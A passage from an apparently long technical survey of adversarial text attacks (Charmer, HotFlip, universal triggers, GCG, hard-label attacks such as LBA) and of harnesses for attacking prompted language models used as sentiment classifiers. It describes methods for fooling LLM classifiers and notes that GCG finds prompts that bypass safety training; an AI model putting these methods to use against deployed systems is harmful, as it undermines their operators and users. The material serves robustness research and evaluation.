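However, breaking a word into odd fragments may not be enough to confuse an instruction-tuned model. A typo changes both the tokens and the visible text, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) points out. Researchers can test the effect of the tokens alone by retokenising a text, which means splitting it into different tokens without changing any letters.

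Instruction-tuned models cope fairly well with text that is split into tokens in unusual ways. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a small Llama model became robust to unusual splits after training on instructions and responses, but not after training on similar texts without the instructions. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) proposes that when instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models are given text split into single characters, they reassemble the characters into words internally.

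*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning raised scores but did not make the models more robust to typos. On mathematical word problems in several languages, the scores of the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%. Instruction tuning seems to help a model read correct letters in strange groupings, but to do little when the letters are wrong. This is an inference from separate experiments with different models and tasks.

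Larger models lose less accuracy to typos than smaller ones, but still lose some. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found this by adding typos to between one and 16 tokens in questions that each model had answered correctly. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, also found that scale reduced the problem without removing it. Training with BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how the tokeniser splits words, reduced it further.

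None of these experiments measured sentiment, and Li and colleagues' random edits showed that random typos are a weak guide to what an attacker can do. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tested typos selected by an attack, DeepWordBug. They ran it against three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and it generally lowered accuracy less than an attack that replaced whole words. They suggest that tokenisation absorbs small spelling changes, but they did not test this. Another possibility, supported by the results for Charmer, is that DeepWordBug searches badly.

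### Charmer: a better search for the same kind of error

Charmer limits its changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. "Hello" is one edit from "Helo" or "Hallo" and two from "Haloo". In the SST-2 experiments, Charmer could make at most ten edits per text.

Even one edit offers many choices. An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions where a character could change, counting the gaps between letters, and the dataset uses 55 different characters. Trying every character in every position, along with every deletion, would take about 12,000 queries. Charmer therefore works in two stages:

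1. It puts a space in each position in turn, or removes the space if there is one already, and keeps the 20 positions where this does the most damage.
2. It tries every character in those 20 positions and keeps the most damaging edit.

This takes about 1,300 queries. If the label has not changed, Charmer repeats both stages on the edited text. TextBugger ranks the words in a sentence only once, so its ranking can become outdated as edits accumulate.

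Damage here means the score of the most likely wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and the attack succeeds when this difference reaches zero. Many of the edits do not look like typing errors. For example, BERT changed its classification of "a charming and often affecting journey" when Charmer replaced the "c" in "charming" with "%". Inserted punctuation marks and symbols were the most common edits overall.

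An attack can change a text's meaning even when the edit distance is small. In an example from another task, Charmer changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched", which removes the negation. Misspellings are less likely than synonyms to change the meaning, but they still need checking.

Charmer also exposed a weakness in defences that correct typos before the text reaches the classifier. Earlier tests had barred attackers from changing the first or last letter of a word, editing a word twice, editing very short words, or using anything except lowercase letters. Under those rules, Charmer's success rate against one defended BERT model was 0.96%. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted only the lowercase rule, it rose to 98.09%. A different corrector changed "ch rming" to "cold running", which removed the praise from the text.

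Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, prompted to act as a classifier. The prompt consisted of the question "Is the given review positive or negative?", the review, and the words "The answer is", with no solved examples. The researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to the two classes as the next token, rather than letting it write an answer, and the attack used these probabilities as its scores. The attack could change only the review.

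Querying a model this size takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used a quicker version, Charmer-Fast, which considers only the best position for each edit. They also hid each token in turn to find the ten that mattered most, and searched for edit positions only within those. The table compares three misspelling attacks on SST-2, with the average number of character edits in brackets.

| Attack | Success against fine-tuned BERT | Success against prompted Llama 2 |
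|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.49% (5.97) | 41.89% (8.99) |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% (3.74) | 50.82% (5.24) |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% (1.74) | 95.47% (2.55) |

Charmer-Fast succeeds nearly as often against Llama 2 as against BERT, with fewer than three character edits on average. With only the two older attacks, Llama 2 would look much more robust than BERT. The result was similar for Vicuna 7B, another instruction-tuned model, where Charmer-Fast succeeded 91.89% of the time and TextBugger 23.01%.

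The comparison is not quite even, because the attacks follow different rules. TextBugger requires a similarity score of at least 0.8, while Charmer has no minimum. Charmer's edited texts for Llama 2 averaged 0.83 and TextBugger's averaged 0.89, so some of Charmer's successes would probably have failed TextBugger's threshold. TextBugger's edit counts also include whole-word substitutions, each of which can take several character edits.

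Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not report Llama 2's clean accuracy on SST-2, so its accuracy under attack is unknown. They also used only one prompt template for each model on this task. Their results show that misspellings can defeat a prompted sentiment classifier that splits words into subword tokens, but not how much of the 95.47% depends on the prompt.

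## How does HotFlip use gradients to choose an edit?

TextFooler, PWWS and Charmer find damaging edits by submitting many edited texts and comparing the scores. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker with white-box access can instead estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single run of the model. HotFlip uses derivatives to choose the edit itself, while TextBugger's white-box version uses them only to choose which word to edit.

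### A swap as a vector

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time. These classifiers receive each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character being represented is 1 and the others are 0. If the alphabet were only a, b, c and d, the letter b would be (0, 1, 0, 0) and d would be (0, 0, 0, 1). Replacing b with d means adding v = (0, −1, 0, 1) to the vector for b.

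The attacker wants to increase the classifier's loss, J, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. The loss is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and right, and it rises as that probability falls. The gradient of J contains one derivative for each entry of each one-hot vector in the text. A first-order approximation treats J as a straight line around the current text x, so the change in loss from the swap at position i is roughly:

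J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = ∂J/∂x_i(d) − ∂J/∂x_i(b)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Since v is 0 except for one −1 and one 1, the estimate is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one.

HotFlip runs the text through the model once to compute the loss (a forward pass), then works back from the loss to the input to compute all the derivatives (a backward pass). For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, this gives 14,000 derivatives, and HotFlip can score each swap with a single subtraction. Testing the swaps one by one would take almost 14,000 forward passes.

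HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. It treats both edits as a series of swaps, because an insertion shifts each later character in the word one place to the right and a deletion shifts them to the left. The estimate for a series of N swaps is the sum of N estimates, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide it by √(2N), the length of the combined vector, to make it comparable with the estimate for a single swap.

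### The same score with embeddings

Most models that read words or subword tokens look up an embedding for each one in a table. Looking up a row has no derivative, but Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain that multiplying the one-hot vector by the whole table gives the same row, and multiplication does have one. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, the one-hot derivative for any word is that word's embedding multiplied by g. HotFlip's estimate then becomes:

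score = (new embedding − old embedding) · g

Take embeddings with only two numbers. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1.0) and the old word's embedding is (1, 1).

| Candidate | New minus old | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.2, −0.8) | (−0.2 × 0.5) + (−0.8 × −1.0) = 0.7 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.8, −0.1) | (−0.8 × 0.5) + (−0.1 × −1.0) = −0.3 |

The attacker would choose the first candidate. Both are about equally far from the old word (0.82 and 0.81), but only the first lies in a direction that increases the loss. If the classifier had given the correct label a probability of 90%, its loss would have been 0.105. Adding the estimated increase of 0.7 gives 0.805, which corresponds to a probability of 45% for the correct label. With two classes, the label would flip if the estimate were exact.

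The old word contributes the same amount to every score at its position, so an attacker who has already chosen the position can leave that contribution out. *CamoDocs* (2026) omits it when using the estimate to plant misleading documents for language models to retrieve. An attacker comparing swaps at different positions has to include it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) does so because its method picks the position and the new token together.

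### Searching for several edits

Changing the label may take several swaps, and each swap alters the gradient for the next one. HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient after every edit and adds up the estimates. A greedy search would keep only the best text at each step. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several texts, so a swap that initially looks second-best can still win if it combines well with a later one. With a beam width of b and at most r edits, the search works like this:

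1. Compute the gradient for the original text and keep the b swaps with the highest scores.
2. Compute a new gradient for each of the b edited texts, and add the score of each possible next swap to that text's running total.
3. Keep the b highest totals and repeat, up to r edits.

HotFlip's beam search takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes, where b is the beam width and r is the number of edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam width of 10 and let the attack change up to 10% of the characters. For a 200-character text, that means up to 20 edits and about 200 passes of each kind. A beam search that tested every swap exactly would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

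### Where the estimate fails

The straight line is only reliable near the current text, and replacing a word can be a large jump. In the example, the second candidate's score of −0.3 implies that the loss would fall from 0.105 to −0.195, which is impossible because the probability of the correct label would have to exceed 1. The estimate is negative because the straight line keeps falling where the real loss flattens out near 0.

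Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how often the gradient's estimate is right in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*. They attacked dense retrievers, which search for documents by comparing embeddings, and ranked token swaps both by the gradient and by their true effect. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. The figures might differ for a sentiment classifier, but they suggest that the gradient is better at producing a shortlist than at choosing the best swap.

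Later methods therefore add a second stage that tests the most promising swaps with real forward passes. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found that testing more candidates greatly improved their attack on a sentiment classifier, while a wider beam helped little or not at all.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, reduce the error differently, by considering only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the current token's, where the straight-line approximation should be more accurate. They then test the eight most promising.

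A synonym attack already restricts candidates to nearby words, so the gradient estimate should be most accurate there, but it also saves less work. If a review has ten replaceable words with 50 synonyms each, an attacker can test all 500 single-word swaps. The gradient is most useful when the attacker may use any character or token.

### The original results

Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its error rate on unedited articles was 8.27%. HotFlip had a success rate of 98.16% using only swaps. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for an article about the South African township of Soweto from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

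In a separate test, HotFlip could also insert and delete characters, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier reached a set level of confidence in the wrong topic. At a level of 90%, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. At 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Training the classifier on HotFlip's edits reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The attack used in training was weaker than the one used at test time because it skipped the beam search and made all its swaps at once from a single gradient.

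In the word-level experiment, by contrast, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a CNN trained on SST-2 and found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, about 2% of the sentences the CNN had classified correctly. Each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The attack could not replace stop words or change a word into another form of itself.

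Some of the 41 are odd. In one, the attack changed "good" to "terrific" in a sentence calling "Enigma" a good name for such a deliberately obtuse film. The review is still just as hostile, but the stronger praise misled the classifier.

### Why so few word swaps worked

The similarity rule limits how much damage a swap can do. If two embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. HotFlip's estimate for the swap is then at most 0.63 times the length of the gradient. It reaches this maximum only if the change from the original word's embedding to the synonym's points in exactly the same direction as the gradient, which is unlikely with few synonyms to choose from.

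The character attack, by contrast, could only turn a word into a string outside the vocabulary, a rule meant to avoid changing one real word into another. A character-level classifier builds a representation of any string from its letters, and one wrong letter can change that representation greatly. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "past" to "pas!t", the closest words became "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", and when they changed "local" to "loral", the closest was "moral".

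The character attack could also make many more edits and was tested on a different classifier and task, so comparing the two success rates does not isolate the effect of the similarity rule. But another white-box attack shows that word swaps can often succeed when the rules are looser. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) used WordNet synonyms with no similarity threshold. Their attack computes the classifier's internal representation of the text with each synonym in place, then picks the synonym that moves the representation furthest towards the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

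On IMDB reviews, this attack succeeded 96.12% of the time against a CNN and 99.09% of the time against a recurrent network. It replaced about 3% of the words, or around eight words in a review of average length. In one example, changing only "tedious" to "wordy" turned a 99% negative prediction into a positive one. The 2% figure for HotFlip therefore probably reflects strict constraints and a limit of two edits, and shouldn't be taken as evidence that white-box access is of little use for choosing words.

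### What changes with an instruction-tuned model

Four things change when the classifier is an instruction-tuned model with a prompt.

A prompted model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, not only to the two label words. The attacker's loss can be the negative log-probability of the correct label word, such as "positive", at the point where the model should answer. Increasing this loss does not always flip the label, because the probability may move to a word that is neither label, such as "mixed".

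The backward pass produces a gradient for every token in the prompt, including those in the fixed template that contains the instruction. The attacker has to ignore the template's gradients and edit only the review. Otherwise the search might replace "negative" in the instruction, which would change the task instead of testing how the model classifies the review.

HotFlip now swaps tokens, many of which are fragments of words. If a model splits "selfish" into "self" and "ish", replacing the first token with "fool" produces "foolish", but most other replacements produce a non-word. A search over single tokens therefore produces both misspellings and different words, and a synonym rule cannot be applied to a fragment. An attacker who wants synonyms has to work with whole words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this on Llama,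 OPT and T5 by averaging the gradients of a word's tokens.

The attack edits a list of tokens, but a user submits text, which the tokeniser splits again. Suppose the tokeniser splits the misspelling "folish" into "fol" and "ish", and the attacker replaces "ish" with "low". The text is now "follow", which the tokeniser may well treat as a single token. The model then receives an input that the attack never scored, and the label may not flip.

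This kind of mismatch occurs even in ordinary text generated by a model. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B, in which mismatches typically affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one affected token. An attack may cause more mismatches because it can join fragments that rarely occur together.

The remedy is to turn each edited list of tokens back into text, tokenise it again, and measure the loss on the result. Wallace and colleagues recomputed the tokens after each replacement when they attacked GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the problem rarely affected the search, but they were optimising strings of only three to six tokens. Wu and colleagues instead exclude in advance any token that changes when decoded and encoded again.

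The gradient itself is still not hard to obtain if the model's weights are public. Wu and colleagues used the same first-order estimate on ten instruction-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, to find "glitch tokens", which a model fails to repeat when asked. Their results are therefore not evidence about sentiment classification.

### From edited reviews to nonsense strings

HotFlip runs a new search for each text. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this as one of HotFlip's main drawbacks, since the search on one text produces nothing that can be used on the next. Wallace and colleagues adapted the method to find a universal trigger, a short string that changes the prediction when an attacker adds it to almost any input.

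Wallace and colleagues' search starts with "the the the" at the front of every review in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch, shortlists 20 replacements for each word, and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the wrong label. They banned sentiment words to rule out obvious solutions, such as adding "amazing" to negative reviews. The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. One added word reduced it to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%.

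In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used almost the same search to make a model more accurate. They kept the reviews unchanged and optimised the words around them, so that BERT and RoBERTa would fill a blank with a word matching the correct label. With the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each sentence, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of SST-2 correctly without fine-tuning, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. They note that the method also works for models that generate text from left to right, if the answer comes last.

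GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the search to find prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, GCG picks a random position, samples replacements from those with the most promising gradients, and keeps the one with the lowest loss, as measured by a forward pass. Su and colleagues describe a similar random-position search under the name HotFlip, although the original HotFlip scores every position.

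*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports GCG attacks on IMDB sentiment classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. Adding computation to the attack generally raised its success rate less for the larger models.

Universal triggers and GCG strings are often nonsense, and later work has tried to make them harder to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that looked natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for sensible phrases, because simple checks can detect nonsense ones. Even a fluent trigger still adds text to the review rather than rewording it.

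Adding a string such as "zoning tapping fiennes" to a review can meet the strict definition of an adversarial example, since the string does not turn praise into criticism. But the success rate of this attack is not comparable with that of a synonym or misspelling attack. The first measures how often irrelevant text overrides a review, while the second measures how often small changes to the wording stop the classifier from recognising the same opinion.

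## How can these attacks be run against a model that is only prompted?

TextFooler, PWWS and the score-based version of TextBugger need a probability for each class, but a prompted model returns words. To connect the two, an experimenter writes a harness, a program that does four things with every edited review:

1. It inserts the review into the prompt template.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
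3. It converts the response into a probability for each class.
4. It passes these probabilities to the attack, which chooses the next edit.

As with HotFlip, the attack should be able to edit only the review, not the template. Dubrovsky and colleagues connected the TextAttack library to language models for their multiple-choice tests and also allowed edits to the system instruction.

### Turning label words into probabilities

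The harness can read off the probabilities that the model gives the two label words at the point where the answer should begin, then rescale them to add up to 1:

p(positive) = P("positive") / [P("positive") + P("negative")]

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.20. These add up to 0.80, so the rescaled probabilities are 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Dubrovsky and colleagues applied a softmax to only the model's raw scores for the four answer options A, B, C and D, which is equivalent to rescaling their probabilities in this way.

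The formula ignores the remaining 0.20, which belongs to other tokens. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), these tokens cannot change the predicted label if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. Here the gap is 0.40, so "negative" would still have the lower probability if it received the whole 0.20. If the label words had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, the gap would be only 0.10, and the same 0.20 could change the predicted label.

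The formula is least reliable when both label words are unlikely. If an edit reduces the probability of "positive" to 0.02 and "negative" to 0.03, the rescaled probability of "negative" is 0.60 and the attack counts as a success, although the model would almost always write something else. A harness should therefore log the total probability of the label words and check each apparent success by having the model generate its answer.

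Some of the missing probability may belong to the same answer in another form. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different strings for one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. For a sentiment classifier, the most common case is capitalisation, because "positive" and "Positive" are usually different tokens. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

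| | Lower case | Capitalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Negative | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

A harness that counts only the lower-case label words gives "positive" a probability of 70%. If it adds together the lower-case and capitalized forms of each word, "positive" gets 47%, so the label is negative. The harness also needs to include the forms with a leading space.

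*kNN-Prompt* (2022) also counts each label word's five nearest neighbours in GloVe and its synonyms in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. This is risky for sentiment because some GloVe neighbours have the opposite meaning. Holtzman and colleagues instead adjust each answer's probability for how likely the answer is in that context without the particular question. Either method can change which reviews the classifier gets right, so the experimenter has to choose one before the attack and keep it throughout.

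### When the label is not the first token

A tokeniser may split a label into several tokens. The label's probability is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "neg" has a probability of 0.25 and "ative" has a probability of 0.80 after "neg", then "negative" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

Reading only the first token is quicker, but it works only if the labels begin with different tokens. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses a five-label prompt that includes "very negative" and "very positive". The first token of both is probably "very", so it doesn't show which of the two the model will choose.

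Another difficulty is that a chat model may begin with "The" or "Sure", or reason for several sentences before naming the sentiment, so the label words' probabilities at the first position may have little to do with its eventual answer. In tests on multiple-choice questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write. These probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were.

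One remedy is to end the prompt with words such as "The answer is", because the label should then come next. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this with Llama 2. But this ending prevents the model from reasoning first, so if the real application allows reasoning, the experiment has tested a different classifier from the one in use.

The alternative is to let the model reason and read the probabilities where the label finally appears. By then, the reasoning has usually settled the matter. After a paragraph that ends "so the reviewer clearly enjoyed the film", the model may give "positive" 99%, even if three in ten of its attempts at the same review would have reached the opposite conclusion. The probability the attack needs is an average over all the reasoning r that the model might have written:

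p(positive | review) = Σ_r P(r | review) × p(positive | review, r)

An attack harness cannot average a label's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, so it has to estimate that average from repeated runs or use only the final label.

### When the interface returns only text

Papers differ on whether GPT-4o's probabilities are available. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* treats GPT-4o as a hard-label target, on the grounds that it returns only final predictions. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, obtained its log-probabilities for "positive" and "negative" through the API (the interface programs use to query the model). They used them to explain predictions, not to attack the model, but their method, like a score-based attack, needs scores for many altered versions of each text. Results from hard-label attacks on GPT-4o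 may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the probabilities.

An interface may also list probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If "negative" is missing from the list, the attacker can tell only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. Edits that raise it from 0.0001 to 0.001 may then appear to have no effect, although they bring the attack closer to success.

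If the interface gives no probabilities, the harness can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. If 15 of 20 answers are "positive", the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.10. An attack often needs to detect much smaller changes. To distinguish a probability of 0.75 from one of 0.70 by two standard errors, the harness would need about 640 answers for each version of the review.

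*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) found that sampling 20 answers per text estimated the model's confidence about as well as asking the model how confident it was. The paper still describes sampling as impractical for an attack, because every candidate edit would take 20 calls to the model.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes less compute. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a prompt that asks for the probability of each sentiment label as a Python dictionary, which a harness can pass almost directly to the attack. However, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines this kind of score as one taken only from the model's output words, without any knowledge of its internal state. The scores are also often coarse. If the model writes 0.9 both before and after an edit, the attack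 can't use the score to tell whether the edit helped.

Formento and colleagues got a finer signal by prompting the model twice, first for 20 guesses at the sentiment and then for its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale. The harness converts the ratings into points, from 5 for "Highest" down to 1 for "Lowest", and combines the points and guesses into a probability for each class.

The attack picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the model's stated confidence. On SST-2, it succeeded against Llama 3 8B 19.73% of the time, compared with 9.73% for SSPAttack, the better of two hard-label attacks. The gain was smaller against Mistral 7B, at 17.94% compared with 16.08% for TextHoaxer, the other hard-label attack. When the attack also used the stated confidence to rank words by the effect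 of deleting them, as TextFooler does, the rates rose to 28.32% against Llama and 23.04% against Mistral. A model's stated confidence can therefore guide a search, although the success rates are modest.

### Searching with labels alone

A label alone doesn't show whether an edit has helped until the label changes. A hard-label attack therefore starts with a version of the text that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original, using the label to check after each step that the answer is still wrong.

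Take "A funny film with a superb cast", the invented review from the TextFooler and PWWS example. Random synonyms might turn it into "A laughable picture with a splendid ensemble", which the classifier labels negative. The attack then tries to restore each word:

| Word restored | Resulting review | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | A laughable film with a splendid ensemble | Negative | Keep |
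| cast | A laughable film with a splendid cast | Negative | Keep |
| superb | A laughable film with a superb cast | Negative | Keep |
| funny | A funny film with a superb cast | Positive | Undo |

After four queries, only one changed word remains. Many hard-label attacks start this way and then differ in how they improve the result.

*LBA* (July 2026) introduces an attack of the same name that is designed for small query budgets. It works as follows:

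1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes.
2. Restore original words where the label stays wrong.
3. Pick one of the positions changed in the starting text at random and try another synonym there.
4. Score the new version without querying the classifier. The score is higher if the text is fluent and similar to the original, and if changes at that position have often appeared in earlier successful versions.
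5. Use this score to decide, partly at random, whether the new version is worth a query. If not, discard it at no cost.
6. If the classifier still gets the new version wrong, restore any original words it can spare and continue from there. Repeat from step 3 until the query budget runs out.

Step 3 can return to the same position, so the attack can change an early choice later. Because step 5 is partly random, the attack occasionally keeps a version that looks worse, which helps it explore combinations that a greedy search would miss.

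The researchers attacked three prompted models on 500 texts from each dataset, using at most 50 queries per MR sentence and 200 per Yelp review, including the queries used to find the starting text. For comparison, they ran three other hard-label attacks: TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

| Dataset | Target | Success rate, all four attacks | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the others |
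|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Llama 2 7B | 89.58% | 14.88% | 21.03–25.22% |
| MR | Vicuna 7B | 96.61% | 11.37% | 14.77–16.34% |
| MR | "GPT-4o" | 71.68% | 19.78% | 31.77–33.17% |
| Yelp | Llama 2 7B | 63.11% | 12.94% | 27.86–29.25% |
| Yelp | Vicuna 7B | 74.69% | 9.76% | 22.96–23.82% |
| Yelp | "GPT-4o" | 50.74% | 22.31% | 31.35–34.63% |

The identity of the third model is unclear. It appears as GPT-4o in the results but as GPT-4o-mini-tts, the name of a text-to-speech model, in the description of the experiment.

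All four attacks have the same success rate because they start with the same random procedure. An attack succeeds once this procedure finds a misclassified text, and the later steps only improve that text. The success rates therefore measure how often random synonyms can make these models misclassify a text. LBA's contribution is that it changes fewer words.

The starting procedure checks parts of speech but sets no minimum similarity, which probably explains much of the difference from Formento and colleagues' results. TextHoaxer succeeded against Llama 2 on 89.58% of MR sentences here, but against Llama 3 on only 8.43% of SST-2 sentences in their experiment. Formento and colleagues required an angular similarity of at least 0.84, or a cosine similarity of about 0.88. TextHoaxer's successful edits against Llama 2 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.79, so many would have failed that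 test. The models and prompts also differed.

Some of LBA's edits are plainly bad. One successful attack on Llama 2 changed a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks". In a small evaluation, ten volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of the MR sentences that LBA had edited to fool BERT, so part of LBA's success may come from edits that made the sentiment unclear.

### Errors that look like successes or failures

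Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted model may return any text, so the harness needs rules for answers that are not labels. Suppose it looks for the word "positive" and treats every other answer as negative. If the model responds to an edited positive review with "The writer seems to have enjoyed it", the harness counts the attack as a success, even though the model's answer is correct. Searching for either label word can also give the wrong result, since "This is not a negative review" contains "negative".

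A low limit on answer length can cause the same problem. The *LBA* experiments allowed Llama 2 and Vicuna 15 tokens, which is enough for a label but may cut off an answer that begins with an explanation. The harness should record such an answer as having no label and let the attack continue, since the classifier has not yet given the wrong sentiment. Some newer interfaces avoid most of this. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), for example, describes classifying news articles through OpenAI's Decisions API, a public beta that answers by choosing from given labels.

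A refusal also leaves the review without a label. It may be a fault in a deployed system, especially if harmless edits trigger it, but evaluations should count it separately from mistaking praise for criticism. Label-word scoring can hide refusals because it always produces two probabilities that add up to 1, even if the model would have written "I can't help with that".

Whether an answer of "neutral" counts as a successful attack depends on the prompt template. If the template offers "neutral" as an option, calling a positive review neutral is an error, and an untargeted attack has succeeded. If the template asks only for "positive" or "negative", the model has failed to follow the instruction, and the main success rate should exclude the answer. A second rate can include it for readers who care about any loss of the correct label.

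These choices can matter more than the differences between attacks. For example, a model might classify 100 reviews correctly before an attack. Afterwards, it labels 50 correctly, gives 30 the opposite label, calls 10 neutral, refuses to label 6 and gives unreadable answers for 4. The success rate is 30% if only opposite labels count, 40% if neutral answers also count and 50% if anything except the correct label counts. Only the last definition fits the earlier formula that links the success rate to accuracy under attack. A paper should therefore report the number of answers without a label alongside both rates. It should also count unreadable answers to unedited reviews as errors in clean accuracy and leave those reviews out of the attack.

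### Flips that happen by chance

Random sampling can make an attack appear to succeed even when none of its edits has any effect. Most chat interfaces have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose a model correctly answers "positive" 95% of the time for a review and "negative" otherwise, and that none of the attack's edits changes this. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would then have a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance of reporting a success within 100 queries.

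Formento and colleagues ran the attacks at a temperature close to 0 and again at 0.7. At the higher temperature, the success rate of their own attack on Llama 3 rose from 19.73% to 35.79%, while SSPAttack's fell from 9.73% to 5.42%. The pattern was the same on Mistral. Random variation in the model's answers may help an attack that can stop after one lucky answer and hurt one that needs a long series of correct labels, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

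Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this noise, though a hosted model may still vary slightly. If the real application uses a higher temperature, the experimenter can retest each final text with several new queries and count a success only if most of the answers are wrong. The unedited review needs the same test. These queries must bypass any stored answers, or the harness will return the earlier answer again. To estimate how many successes occur by chance, the experimenter can also run a control "attack" that resubmits the original review unchanged, as many times as the real attack submits edited versions.

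### Reviews that lose part of their text

A harness may cut long reviews to fit a length limit. If the attack edits words beyond the cut, those edits never reach the model, and the attack appears to fail. Truncation can also make an attack appear to succeed. Misspellings often split into more tokens than the original words, so they can push a review's last sentence past the limit. If that sentence contained the verdict, the label may change because the sentence was cut.

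The harness should check the length of the complete prompt before every query. If any of the prompt is missing, the result is void, and the experimenter should fix the limit and run the attack again. The experimenter can shorten all the reviews before the experiment, as long as someone checks that the shorter versions still express the labelled sentiment.

Text can be lost during the attack itself. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech and other texts that a prompted classifier had labelled correctly. On two spam datasets, the simpler of their two methods succeeded more often against Llama 3 70B, for example 73.96% of the time compared with 63.54%. When they read the results, they found that many of the simpler method's texts were short fragments of the originals that had passed a similarity check by the same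 Llama model. A fragment that no longer contains the original message should not count as a success, whatever its similarity score.

### The cost in queries

At the average number of queries per text that Jin and colleagues measured for TextFooler against BERT, an attack on 1,000 texts takes:

- MR: 1,000 × 166 = 166,000 calls
- IMDB: 1,000 × 1,134 = 1,134,000 calls, or about 1.13 million

At one call per second, the MR attack would take 46 hours and the IMDB attack 13 days. The harness can shorten this by sending calls in parallel, since TextFooler's deletions are independent of one another, as are the synonyms for a single word. It still has to finish each word before starting the next.

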